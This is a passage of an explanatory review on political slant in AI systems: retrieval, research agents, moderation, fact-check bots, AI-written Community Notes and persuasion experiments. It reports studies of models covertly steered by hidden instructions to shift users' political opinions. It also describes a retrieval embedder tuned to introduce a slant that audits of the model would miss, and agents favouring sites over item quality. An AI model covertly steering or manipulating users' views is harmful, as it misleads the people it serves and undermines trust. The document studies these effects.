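The model still determines which reason comes first in the answer and which is left out. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, answers to the same question differed slightly in slant although their sources hardly differed. The citations the model then attaches can also mislead, either because the cited page does not support the sentence or because the outlet's name does not indicate who funds it.

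### A simple weighting model

A short formula describes how much of the model's own slant survives retrieval. Let *m* be the stance of the model's answer without documents, *r* the average stance of the retrieved texts and *a* the stance of the final answer, each on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Then

*a* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the model's prior stance. If *m* is −0.4, *r* is +0.2 and *w* is 0.3, the answer's stance is 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.12 + 0.14 = +0.02, which is almost neutral.

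The same model would give different answers with other texts. Neutral texts (*r* = 0) would dilute its slant to −0.12, so *w* is the pass-through when the texts have no slant. Texts at +0.6 would replace the model's left-leaning slant with a right-leaning one of +0.30. Texts at −0.6 would add to its slant, and the answer, at −0.54, would lean further left than the model does alone. The answer in the first example is near neutral only because the two slants happen to cancel out, so a different search engine could lead to a more slanted answer.

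The formula is incomplete because it treats the model and the texts as independent. In practice, the model writes the query and often picks which pages to open, so its slant can affect *r*. Suppose the texts' stance is *r*₀ + *k* × *m*, where *r*₀ is what a neutral search would have found and *k* is the strength of the model's influence on the selection. The answer's stance is then

*a* = (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *k*) × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *r*₀

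With *k* = 0.5, *r*₀ = +0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the answer moves from +0.02 to −0.12, and the effective weight of the model's prior stance rises from 0.3 to 0.65. An experiment that gives every model the same documents can measure *w* but not *k*.

Convovo's election test suggests that the model's total influence can be large, because GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 mostly chose opposite parties even with web search on. Either the models gave little weight to the pages they found or they found different pages, and the test cannot show which.

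### How much weight models give to documents

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring *w* in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*. They gave six open models 200 controversial political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, first without documents and then with the single document that the embedder ranked highest. These documents had an average lean of −0.43, on a scale from −1 (fully liberal) to +1 (fully conservative). The last column of the table gives *w*, calculated from the first formula above.

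| Model | Lean without documents | Lean with one document | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.95 |

In all six cases, the model's lean when given a document fell between its lean without one and that of the documents, as a weighted average would. The Llama and Mistral models started far to the left of the documents and moved most of the way towards them. Gemma 9B started close to neutral, and the same documents moved it to the left. Gemma 27B barely moved.

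Kim and colleagues themselves use a formula that adds the documents' lean to the model's full lean. Taken literally, it predicts that left-leaning documents push a left-leaning model further left, but the opposite happened for four of the six models. The formula accounts for this difference only through an error term, so the weighted average seems to describe these results better.

They also retrained the embedder in steps to favour conservative documents, and the models' answers moved to the right roughly linearly. Llama 405B's answers became neutral when the documents averaged +0.04. Its lean had moved about as far as the documents' lean, which again implies a *w* close to zero. Llama 8B's answers became neutral at +0.40 and Mistral's at +0.53, which implies a *w* of 0.4 to 0.5, well above the table's figures. The values for the smaller models are therefore uncertain. Still, an embedder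 with 109 million parameters offset the lean of a model with 405 billion. A company could use the same method to introduce a slant, and an audit of the model alone would not detect it.

The test used one document and a forced choice, and the models date from 2024. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several documents by giving each position in the list its own weight. In 17 of 24 settings, a weighted sum of the documents' leans predicted the answers' lean for new combinations of documents. Each position mattered less as the list grew. Some positions had negative weights, meaning that a document there was associated with a small shift away from its own lean. The pattern differed between models. A plain average of the documents' stances is therefore only a first approximation to *r*.

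The weight also depends on the question. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested models with ambiguous situations. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". Before answering, the model received ten sentences from a collection of either stereotypes, such as the claim that women cannot drive, or the same claims about the opposite group. The score was the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones.

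Stereotyped sentences raised the score for gender in all 16 models. The score rose from −0.5 to 12.2 in the larger post-trained Qwen model and from 2.1 to 9.7 in OpenAI's o4-mini. Reversed stereotypes lowered the score in 13 models and raised it slightly in three. The sentences had much less effect when the question stated who had taken the notes. Political questions often resemble the questions that left this out, since nothing in them settles the answer. However, a collection of blunt stereotypes is far more one-sided than ordinary web search results.

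### Accurate but one-sided documents

A selection of true documents can still be slanted, so removing false ones would not solve the problem. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a document collection covering 42 controversial topics and added two to seven documents per topic, all on the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that their sources supported them. For each of 210 questions, the system fetched 50 documents and gave the five highest-ranked to Claude Opus 4.8. Another model scored each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1).

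Adding two documents per topic, on average 6.4% of the collection's argumentative material on that topic, moved the average score to +0.115 or −0.129, depending on which side the documents took. Adding seven per topic, or 18.9%, moved it about three times as far. The researchers then tried two remedies: an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides, and a small classifier that sorted the retrieved documents by stance so that the system could pass on two supportive, two opposing and one neutral document. The table shows the average scores with seven added documents per topic.

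| What Claude received | Supportive documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction did little by itself, presumably because it cannot supply arguments that the documents lack. This qualifies the earlier finding that simply asking for neutrality made answers look less slanted to readers. When the documents are one-sided, such a request could make the tone more careful without changing which arguments appear.

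Four other models also followed the added documents. When the researchers replaced supportive additions with opposing ones, the average score moved by 0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 0.41 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma models reacted least in both this experiment and Kim and colleagues' experiment, though the models were from different generations. The researchers told all the models to answer only from the documents, which should keep *w* low. A commercial chatbot with freer instructions might rely more on its training.

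Fixed quotas also give the two sides equal space. This is defensible for the policy disputes in the test, but on vaccine safety it would give weak evidence as much space as strong evidence. A system with quotas would therefore first have to identify which questions are open.

### How the wording and language of a question affect the search

The user's politics can also affect *r*. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) used 3,723 pairs of questions to search about 17,000 news articles, half from the left and half from the right. Both questions in a pair concerned the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the first question asked whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the second asked whether it would unfairly eliminate 500,000 jobs.

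All six search methods tested returned articles that leaned further right for the right-leaning questions than for the left-leaning ones. The same tendency appeared with 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. One method matches words and the other five use embedders. Differences in vocabulary explained little of the gap in results between the paired questions, so the embedders apparently respond to the politics of a question as well as to its words.

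This may not be a fault, since someone who asks about job losses may well want articles about them. But it gives ideological mimicry a second route, because a partisan question may change which documents are retrieved as well as how the model responds to them. The researchers did not have a model write answers from the articles, and they sent the questions to the search systems unchanged. A chatbot that writes its own queries could remove the partisan wording.

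A question's language can have a similar effect if one government's media dominate the pages in that language. Li and colleagues asked four models, in English and in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. In one condition, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media. In another, the system searched the state media of every country claiming the territory.

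Answers in different languages diverged more when the models drew on one country's media at a time than when they drew on the pooled media. Articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. The researchers cannot tell whether the English articles are more one-sided or whether models give more weight to English text.

Pooling the sources made the answers more consistent across languages but lowered their agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues use to measure factual accuracy. By that measure, retrieval from state media made answers less accurate in 8 of 16 settings and more accurate in only 2, while retrieval from Wikipedia made them more accurate in 7 of 8. The comparison favours Wikipedia because it was both a source and the standard. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are also old,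 and newer ones may judge sources better.

### Election answers in 2024

Live products choose their own documents, so an audit can capture the combined effect of query, search and model but can rarely separate them. In the week before each of the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the American presidency, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to four search engines and two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot (with web access) and ChatGPT (without). Their *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* counts mentions of parties and issues, so it measures salience but not whether the mentions were favourable.

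When asked about the most important issues in the American election, Google mostly returned topics that mattered more to Republican voters (83%, or 62% without the economy). Bing's results were more balanced, and the mix of issues in Copilot's answers closely resembled Bing's. One would expect this if Copilot took its emphasis from Microsoft's own search engine, with a low *w*. But the American part of the audit includes only 77 chatbot answers, and the European results don't show the same resemblance. In those results, all four search engines, including Bing, mentioned radical-right parties most often, as did ChatGPT, but the researchers don't report this for Copilot.

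The radical right's share of Google's mentions of parties in Europe exceeded its share in the polls by 30 percentage points and its share of media coverage by 17. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to the polls, but not relative to media coverage. It had no web access, so the emphasis probably came from its training data. The products have changed since 2024, and the audit is now mainly useful for showing that the parties a model mentions most can differ from the ones it agrees with. A model that looks left-leaning on questionnaires may still give the radical right the most attention.

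### The sources behind Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending American queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 73.4% for those beginning with "why", so the commuter would probably see an overview. The share was only 7.5% for queries in Google's politics category. Google says that it shows fewer overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria.

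Of the websites that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so an audit of the ordinary results alone would miss some of the model's sources. The cited sites had an average credibility rating of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for sites in the ordinary results, and the gap was similar for political queries. The ratings cover only 60% of the citations and 49% of the ordinary results, and they measure reliability rather than political leaning.

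The researchers also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the cited pages. It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported, mostly because the pages did not address them at all (7.0% of all claims). Claims the pages did not address may come from the training of the model that wrote the overviews, from pages it read but did not cite, or from text the researchers failed to capture. Credible sources did little to prevent unsupported claims. Even a product designed to summarize search results appears to add some material of its own, though the researchers did not test whether these additions are slanted.

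### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some political groups run websites that resemble local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how seven chatbots handle these sites and published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

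The prompts involved 12 of these sites, six from each side, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. With about 24 answers per chatbot, a single answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts as writing that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points". The figures support a weaker claim, because a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a candidate's age or the date of a debate.

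Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the test period. If this explains the difference, the chatbots' citations leaned left because there were more left-leaning pages to cite, and a conservative network could reverse the lean by publishing more.

Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR found a similar network a month later. It had ten sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race, and NPR could not find out who ran them. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that one of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 articles, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon.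 ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, Huo adds, so a search company can apparently keep such pages out of its answers.

In a broader audit, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a single citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet was enough for an answer to count as flawed. The 90% figure therefore combines very different faults and cannot be used to estimate political slant.

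### When retrieval corrects a slant

Retrieval can correct a model when the web contains a reliable answer and the model recognizes it. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots rebutted the false stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search links did.

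The chatbots' answers cited state-linked sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so their advantage over the search engines seems to come from how they judged the pages. ChatGPT, for instance, pointed out that the signature count for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. The summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the links. Google's summaries rebutted most of the stories, while Bing's failed to rebut most of those for which a summary appeared. Web access alone evidently doesn't ensure that a product will rebut such stories, since products that search much the same web differ so widely.

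Earlier products show that search can make answers worse. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit found that chatbots answered every question about false news stories but were wrong 35% of the time. A year earlier, they had often declined to answer. TIME linked the rise in false answers to their new ability to search the web. The 2026 result looks better, but the two tests used different questions and scoring.

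The supply of pages matters in both periods. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Reliable sources are most likely to be available for events that professional reporters and fact-checkers have covered.

In a dispute about values, no fact-check can correct the model, and retrieval mostly replaces the model's slant with that of the highest-ranked pages. Except for Gemma, the models that Kim and colleagues tested gave the documents at least half the weight, and usually much more. They became more moderate because the documents happened to be less left-leaning than the models. Documents to the left of the models would have moved them further left.

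Retrieval is most likely to add a slant on subjects that few outlets cover and that barely appear in the model's training data, such as a new candidate for Congress. The model then has hardly any slant of its own to dilute, and its answer will probably lean the same way as the available pages.

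## Agents and automated judgments

When a chatbot answers from a single search, the reader can open the few pages it cites. But an agent may go through dozens of searches and drafts, and its user sees only the finished report, ranking or decision, not the documents, claims or products it discarded. Something similar happens when a company uses a model to judge other people's text. If the model removes a comment from a forum, for example, other readers never learn that it existed. A slant in such a system can consist entirely of omissions, which are hard to detect from the output.

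### How a small preference can compound

Suppose a newspaper editor asks a research agent for a report on a train strike. The agent filters the documents it finds, extracts claims from the ones it keeps, and writes a summary from some of those claims. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the search returns 50 documents that favour the union and 50 that favour the rail company, with one claim in each. Each step keeps 60% of the pro-union material and 40% of the pro-company material, so it multiplies the ratio of pro-union to pro-company material by 1.5.

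| Stage | Union's side | Company's side | Odds | Union's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After filtering | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| After extracting claims | 18 | 8 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| In the summary | 10.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

An auditor who tested any one of these steps with balanced input would find a 60–40 split and might call it mild, but the editor gets a report with more than three union claims for every company claim.

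A step that ignores stance adds no further slant. If the agent extracted claims from every remaining document without favouring either side, the final odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Using a different model for one step helps only if that model has a different preference. One that favoured the company by 1.5 to 1 would cancel one of the other steps and reduce the union's share to 60%, but one that favoured the union by the same ratio would change nothing. Models from different companies often err in the same direction. A quota for opposing evidence resets the odds to even at the step where it applies, if enough opposing material remains. Because later steps can tilt the mix again, a quota on the first filter still leaves the union with 69% of the summary. Applying the quota to the summary itself reduces the union's share to half.

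The illustration treats the steps as independent. What a real agent reads first can change what it searches for next, which could make the tilt larger or smaller.

### Research agents and the order of evidence

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect with a public agent, Open Deep Research. They gave it 36 debate claims, each with a fixed pool of documents for and against. The search tool listed the supporting documents first in half of the runs and the opposing ones first in the other half. They ran the agent 216 times, with four searches per run, and scored every document's stance from −1 to +1.

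After two documents, the average stance of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read supported a different conclusion (for, against or neutral) from the pool as a whole. The order also affected later behaviour. By the fourth search, the agent wrote different queries in 64% of the paired runs and had chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%.

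These orders are more extreme than an ordinary search engine would produce, and two documents are very few for a research agent. The experiment tested the direction of evidence on debate claims, so it doesn't show whether such agents favour the left or the right. In a second experiment, on 200 medical questions, Xiao and colleagues compared documents chosen by an agent with documents chosen at random. The agent's choices shifted the evidence on a given question in much the same way each time (an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect repetition). Its decisions about when to stop searching had no such regular effect (0.10). Regular effects are the ones that can compound, although the direction of the shift may differ from one question to the next.

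The researchers also developed a statistical correction that estimates the stance of the whole pool and gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose. It reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Simply predicting the stance of every document in the pool before the search gave an error of 0.24, so nearly all the gain came from looking at the whole pool. Outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial agent, because they don't know which documents it could have read.

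### Preferences for particular sources

An agent may also choose a document because of who published it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, particularly the larger ones, consistently preferred certain outlets. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown the outlet's name, but 53% when shown its handle, @apfactcheck.

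The researchers then used real articles from AllSides, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same story side by side. The models' choices depended largely on the outlet and much less on the article. Khan and colleagues argue that this helps explain why earlier studies found a left-leaning skew in the news that models recommend. Readers get the same skewed selection whether models favour an outlet for its politics or its reputation, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is reputation, a developer can hide the outlets' names.

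*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) asked models to rely on a list of ten outlets. Most of the citations went to the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and very few to Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. This pattern was clear in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini almost always ignored the list.

The most thorough test of agents that choose on a user's behalf covers shopping, hotels and academic papers, but not politics. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests and let them search the web. The researchers compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others. For instance, all of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

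These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Agents also chose an unchanged item more often when the researchers put a preferred site's name on it, so the name itself influenced their choices. Preferred sites may also have real advantages that the stated requirements leave out, such as reliable delivery.

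In both studies, models had largely the same preferences, which weakens the case for using a second company's model as a safeguard. Telling models to disregard the source had little effect in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but Song and colleagues reduced the preference with a prompt that countered the models' assumptions about a site, and by supplying information that the listing lacked. Song and colleagues' result may not carry over to news, where an outlet's record is often a good reason to trust it.

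### Summaries and policy advice

The writing step can add a slant even when the sources are balanced, and can also add invented claims. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Another model scored the 450 answers for closeness to the real explanatory memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models between 3.8 and 4.0. The models did well on routine laws, such as those implementing an EU directive, but made up plausible reasons for politically unusual ones.

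Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of local context is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological bias. Their test gives good evidence of the ignorance but little about the bias, since a high score means only that the model reproduced the official case for a law. They also describe how the problem can compound when a busy legislator relies on a model with gaps in its knowledge, since a second model that checks the advice may have the same gaps.

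### Models as moderators

A moderation system usually judges each comment once, so a slant cannot grow over a chain of steps, but it does recur across millions of comments. Debevc and colleagues gave their eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models 13,320 posts, half of them hateful, about ten groups of people and asked whether each post was hate speech. In some runs, they also prompted the model to adopt a political persona.

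Personas could move a model across most of the Political Compass. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.4 on the economic axis with a Marxist persona and +6.9 with a laissez-faire one. Personas had a much smaller effect on moderation. The average probability of a "hate" verdict varied between personas by a standard deviation of at most 0.13, though that is enough to change the verdict on some borderline posts.

Differences between the targeted groups were larger and appeared without any persona. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, which did best for nine of the ten groups on a measure that combines missed hate speech with false alarms. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, accurate to within a point or two.

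| Group | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 96% | 67% |
| Black people | 80% | 63% |
| White people | 69% | 52% |
| Muslims | 69% | 50% |
| Women | 59% | 46% |
| Christians | 60% | 25% |

A forum that used this model would remove two thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and a quarter of those about Christians. These differences do not follow a clear left-right pattern, since the model also caught a larger share of the hate speech against white people than of the hate speech against women. The posts also differed from group to group, and some sets may have been harder to judge.

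The personas steer the models, so results from them can't show how a model's default slant affects moderation. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers are closer to a test of this, and the gaps between them were only a point or two. In a second task, Debevc and colleagues asked the models to label the sentiment of 30 debate topics. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and a centrist one by about 3. An operator who gives a moderation model a political role may therefore get more mistakes without a consistent lean in either direction.

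### Fact-checks on request

X users can ask Grok whether a post is true by replying to it, and could ask a Perplexity bot in the same way. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity.

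Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had produced the same pattern, so it alone is not evidence of slant. The disagreements between the bots are more informative. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, they gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. Each party's supporters tend to ask a different bot, so some of these contradictions will become differences in what the two parties' supporters are told.

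On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The API versions of Grok did about as well as the humans. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. These rates don't measure whether the bots' errors favoured one side. The same paper cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok that found the bot's answers often reached only small audiences.

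### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes reach far more people because X displays them beneath the original post. Volunteers propose short corrections with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. AI writers joined in September 2025. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the newsletter Indicator.

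*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that the researchers' team at X runs under several accounts. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. It is also a real example of a chain that discards most posts out of sight. That month, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts that users had questioned in some way. A small network, trained to predict which posts would end up with a helpful note, passed on 116,649 of them. Two Grok models drafted notes for 76,787 of those. Further filters, several of them also based on Grok, let through notes on 8,981 posts, and human raters approved notes on 946.

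Most of the discarded posts presumably needed no correction. But if Grok were quicker to see an error in one party's posts than in the other's, that preference could affect both the writers and the filters, as in the illustration above. The last step relies on human raters instead, and their rule should stop notes that only one side finds convincing. But they rate each note separately, so the rule can't detect whether notes fall disproportionately on one party's posts. Miller and colleagues do not break down the results by party.

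In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) provide some evidence about slant in the notes themselves. For three months from November 2025, they ran their own AI writer on X, using Grok 4 Fast to search and GPT-5 mini to decide and write. The search prompt asked for sources from across the political spectrum. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

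On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters who gave reasons for criticizing a note called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often than the human ones (15% against 22%), but unnecessary more often (37% against 26%). The smaller advantage among right-leaning raters could reflect a slight lean in the wording, the choice of posts, or the sources, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN several times as often as the human notes did, whereas human writers cited X itself more than any other site.

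Political notes by AI writers pass the raters more often than those by humans. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 15.8% of the AI writers' political notes and 5.7% of the human ones. AI writers can submit a note only if they classify the post as misleading, so they cannot use notes to defend an accurate post that others have attacked.

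Models can also give counterarguments to people's notes instead of writing the notes. In an experiment described in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes on 40 partisan posts and then revised them after GPT-4 argued against their first version. More than 800 people took part, and those who received counterarguments were more likely to write a better note, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

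### Models that grade other models

Much of the evidence in this field depends on models as graders, as do some of the products. When Song and colleagues removed every website's name before a model judged whether an item met the requirements, the model agreed with human judges about as much as the humans agreed with one another. Debevc and colleagues found that their automated judges agreed on whether an answer supported a proposition, but not on the more subjective question of how faithfully it expressed a political persona. A grader may therefore be reliable on a narrow question but unreliable on the broader one that researchers studying slant usually ask. Agreement is also a limited check, since graders that share a slant will agree with each other.

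A small model called ClaimOpinion affects every AI writer on X. Each new writer must submit 50 trial notes, and the model scores whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Only five of the 65 accounts that began this process failed on those scores. But the Community Writer also uses ClaimOpinion to choose among its drafts, and Li and Bakker used it to screen their own drafts. If ClaimOpinion scored corrections of one party's posts slightly higher, that preference would enter all of these systems. X has published the training code, so researchers can test for this by scoring matched notes about politicians from each party.

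## What slanted answers do to the people who read them

A slant that survives training, retrieval and the application may still not persuade anyone. Readers may skim past it, disbelieve it or have already made up their minds. Most experiments on readers test models deliberately steered toward a view, so they show what a government, a company or a campaign could do with a model. They reveal little about the effect of the default slant people might meet when they ask an everyday question, such as why the trains have stopped. Few experiments have tested that effect, and the results of two from 2026 appear to conflict.

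### Conversations with a model that argues for a side

The largest body of evidence on steering comes from Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side.

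Some participants read only a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved readers by about 7 points. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly 4 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the participant, such as their existing opinion, added less than half a point on average. Post-training mattered more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size. A provider's update can therefore make a steered product more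 persuasive even if the operator doesn't change the system prompt.

Chatbots moved opinions about presidential candidates less than opinions about a ballot measure. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that remained a month later. The researchers found similar effects before national elections in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, presumably because fewer voters had firm opinions about it.

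Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' relative influence, because a voter can move three points on a scale of support and still vote the same way, and because advertising reaches people who would never discuss a candidate with a chatbot.

In both sets of experiments, the model openly tried to persuade, but *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested concealed steering. In that study, 299 Democrats and Republicans each used GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions to be liberal, hidden instructions to be conservative, or no instructions to be either. In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure topics before and after asking the model about them. One topic was covenant marriage,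 which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing leftover money between four city services.

Participants shifted their budgets towards the model's slant. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants' opinions on the obscure topics also shifted towards the model's slant in most cases, even when it went against their own party. Republicans with the conservative model did not become more favourable to the conservative topics, probably because they already supported them.

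Fisher and colleagues then compared the three models' arguments about the budget. All three used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they focused on different topics. The conservative model stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed fairness and people in need. A check for manipulative language would therefore have missed the slant, which lay in how the models framed the budget and what they emphasized.

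GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it now does so in written conversation.

### Opinions suggested while people write

Writing assistants can influence people who have not asked for information. Jakesch and colleagues had more than 1,500 people write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

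*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) also found a shift in answers to a later survey, in which 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society. People without a biased assistant were evenly divided, with 33% taking the negative view. If about as many took the positive view, the assistant raised agreement by about 12 percentage points.

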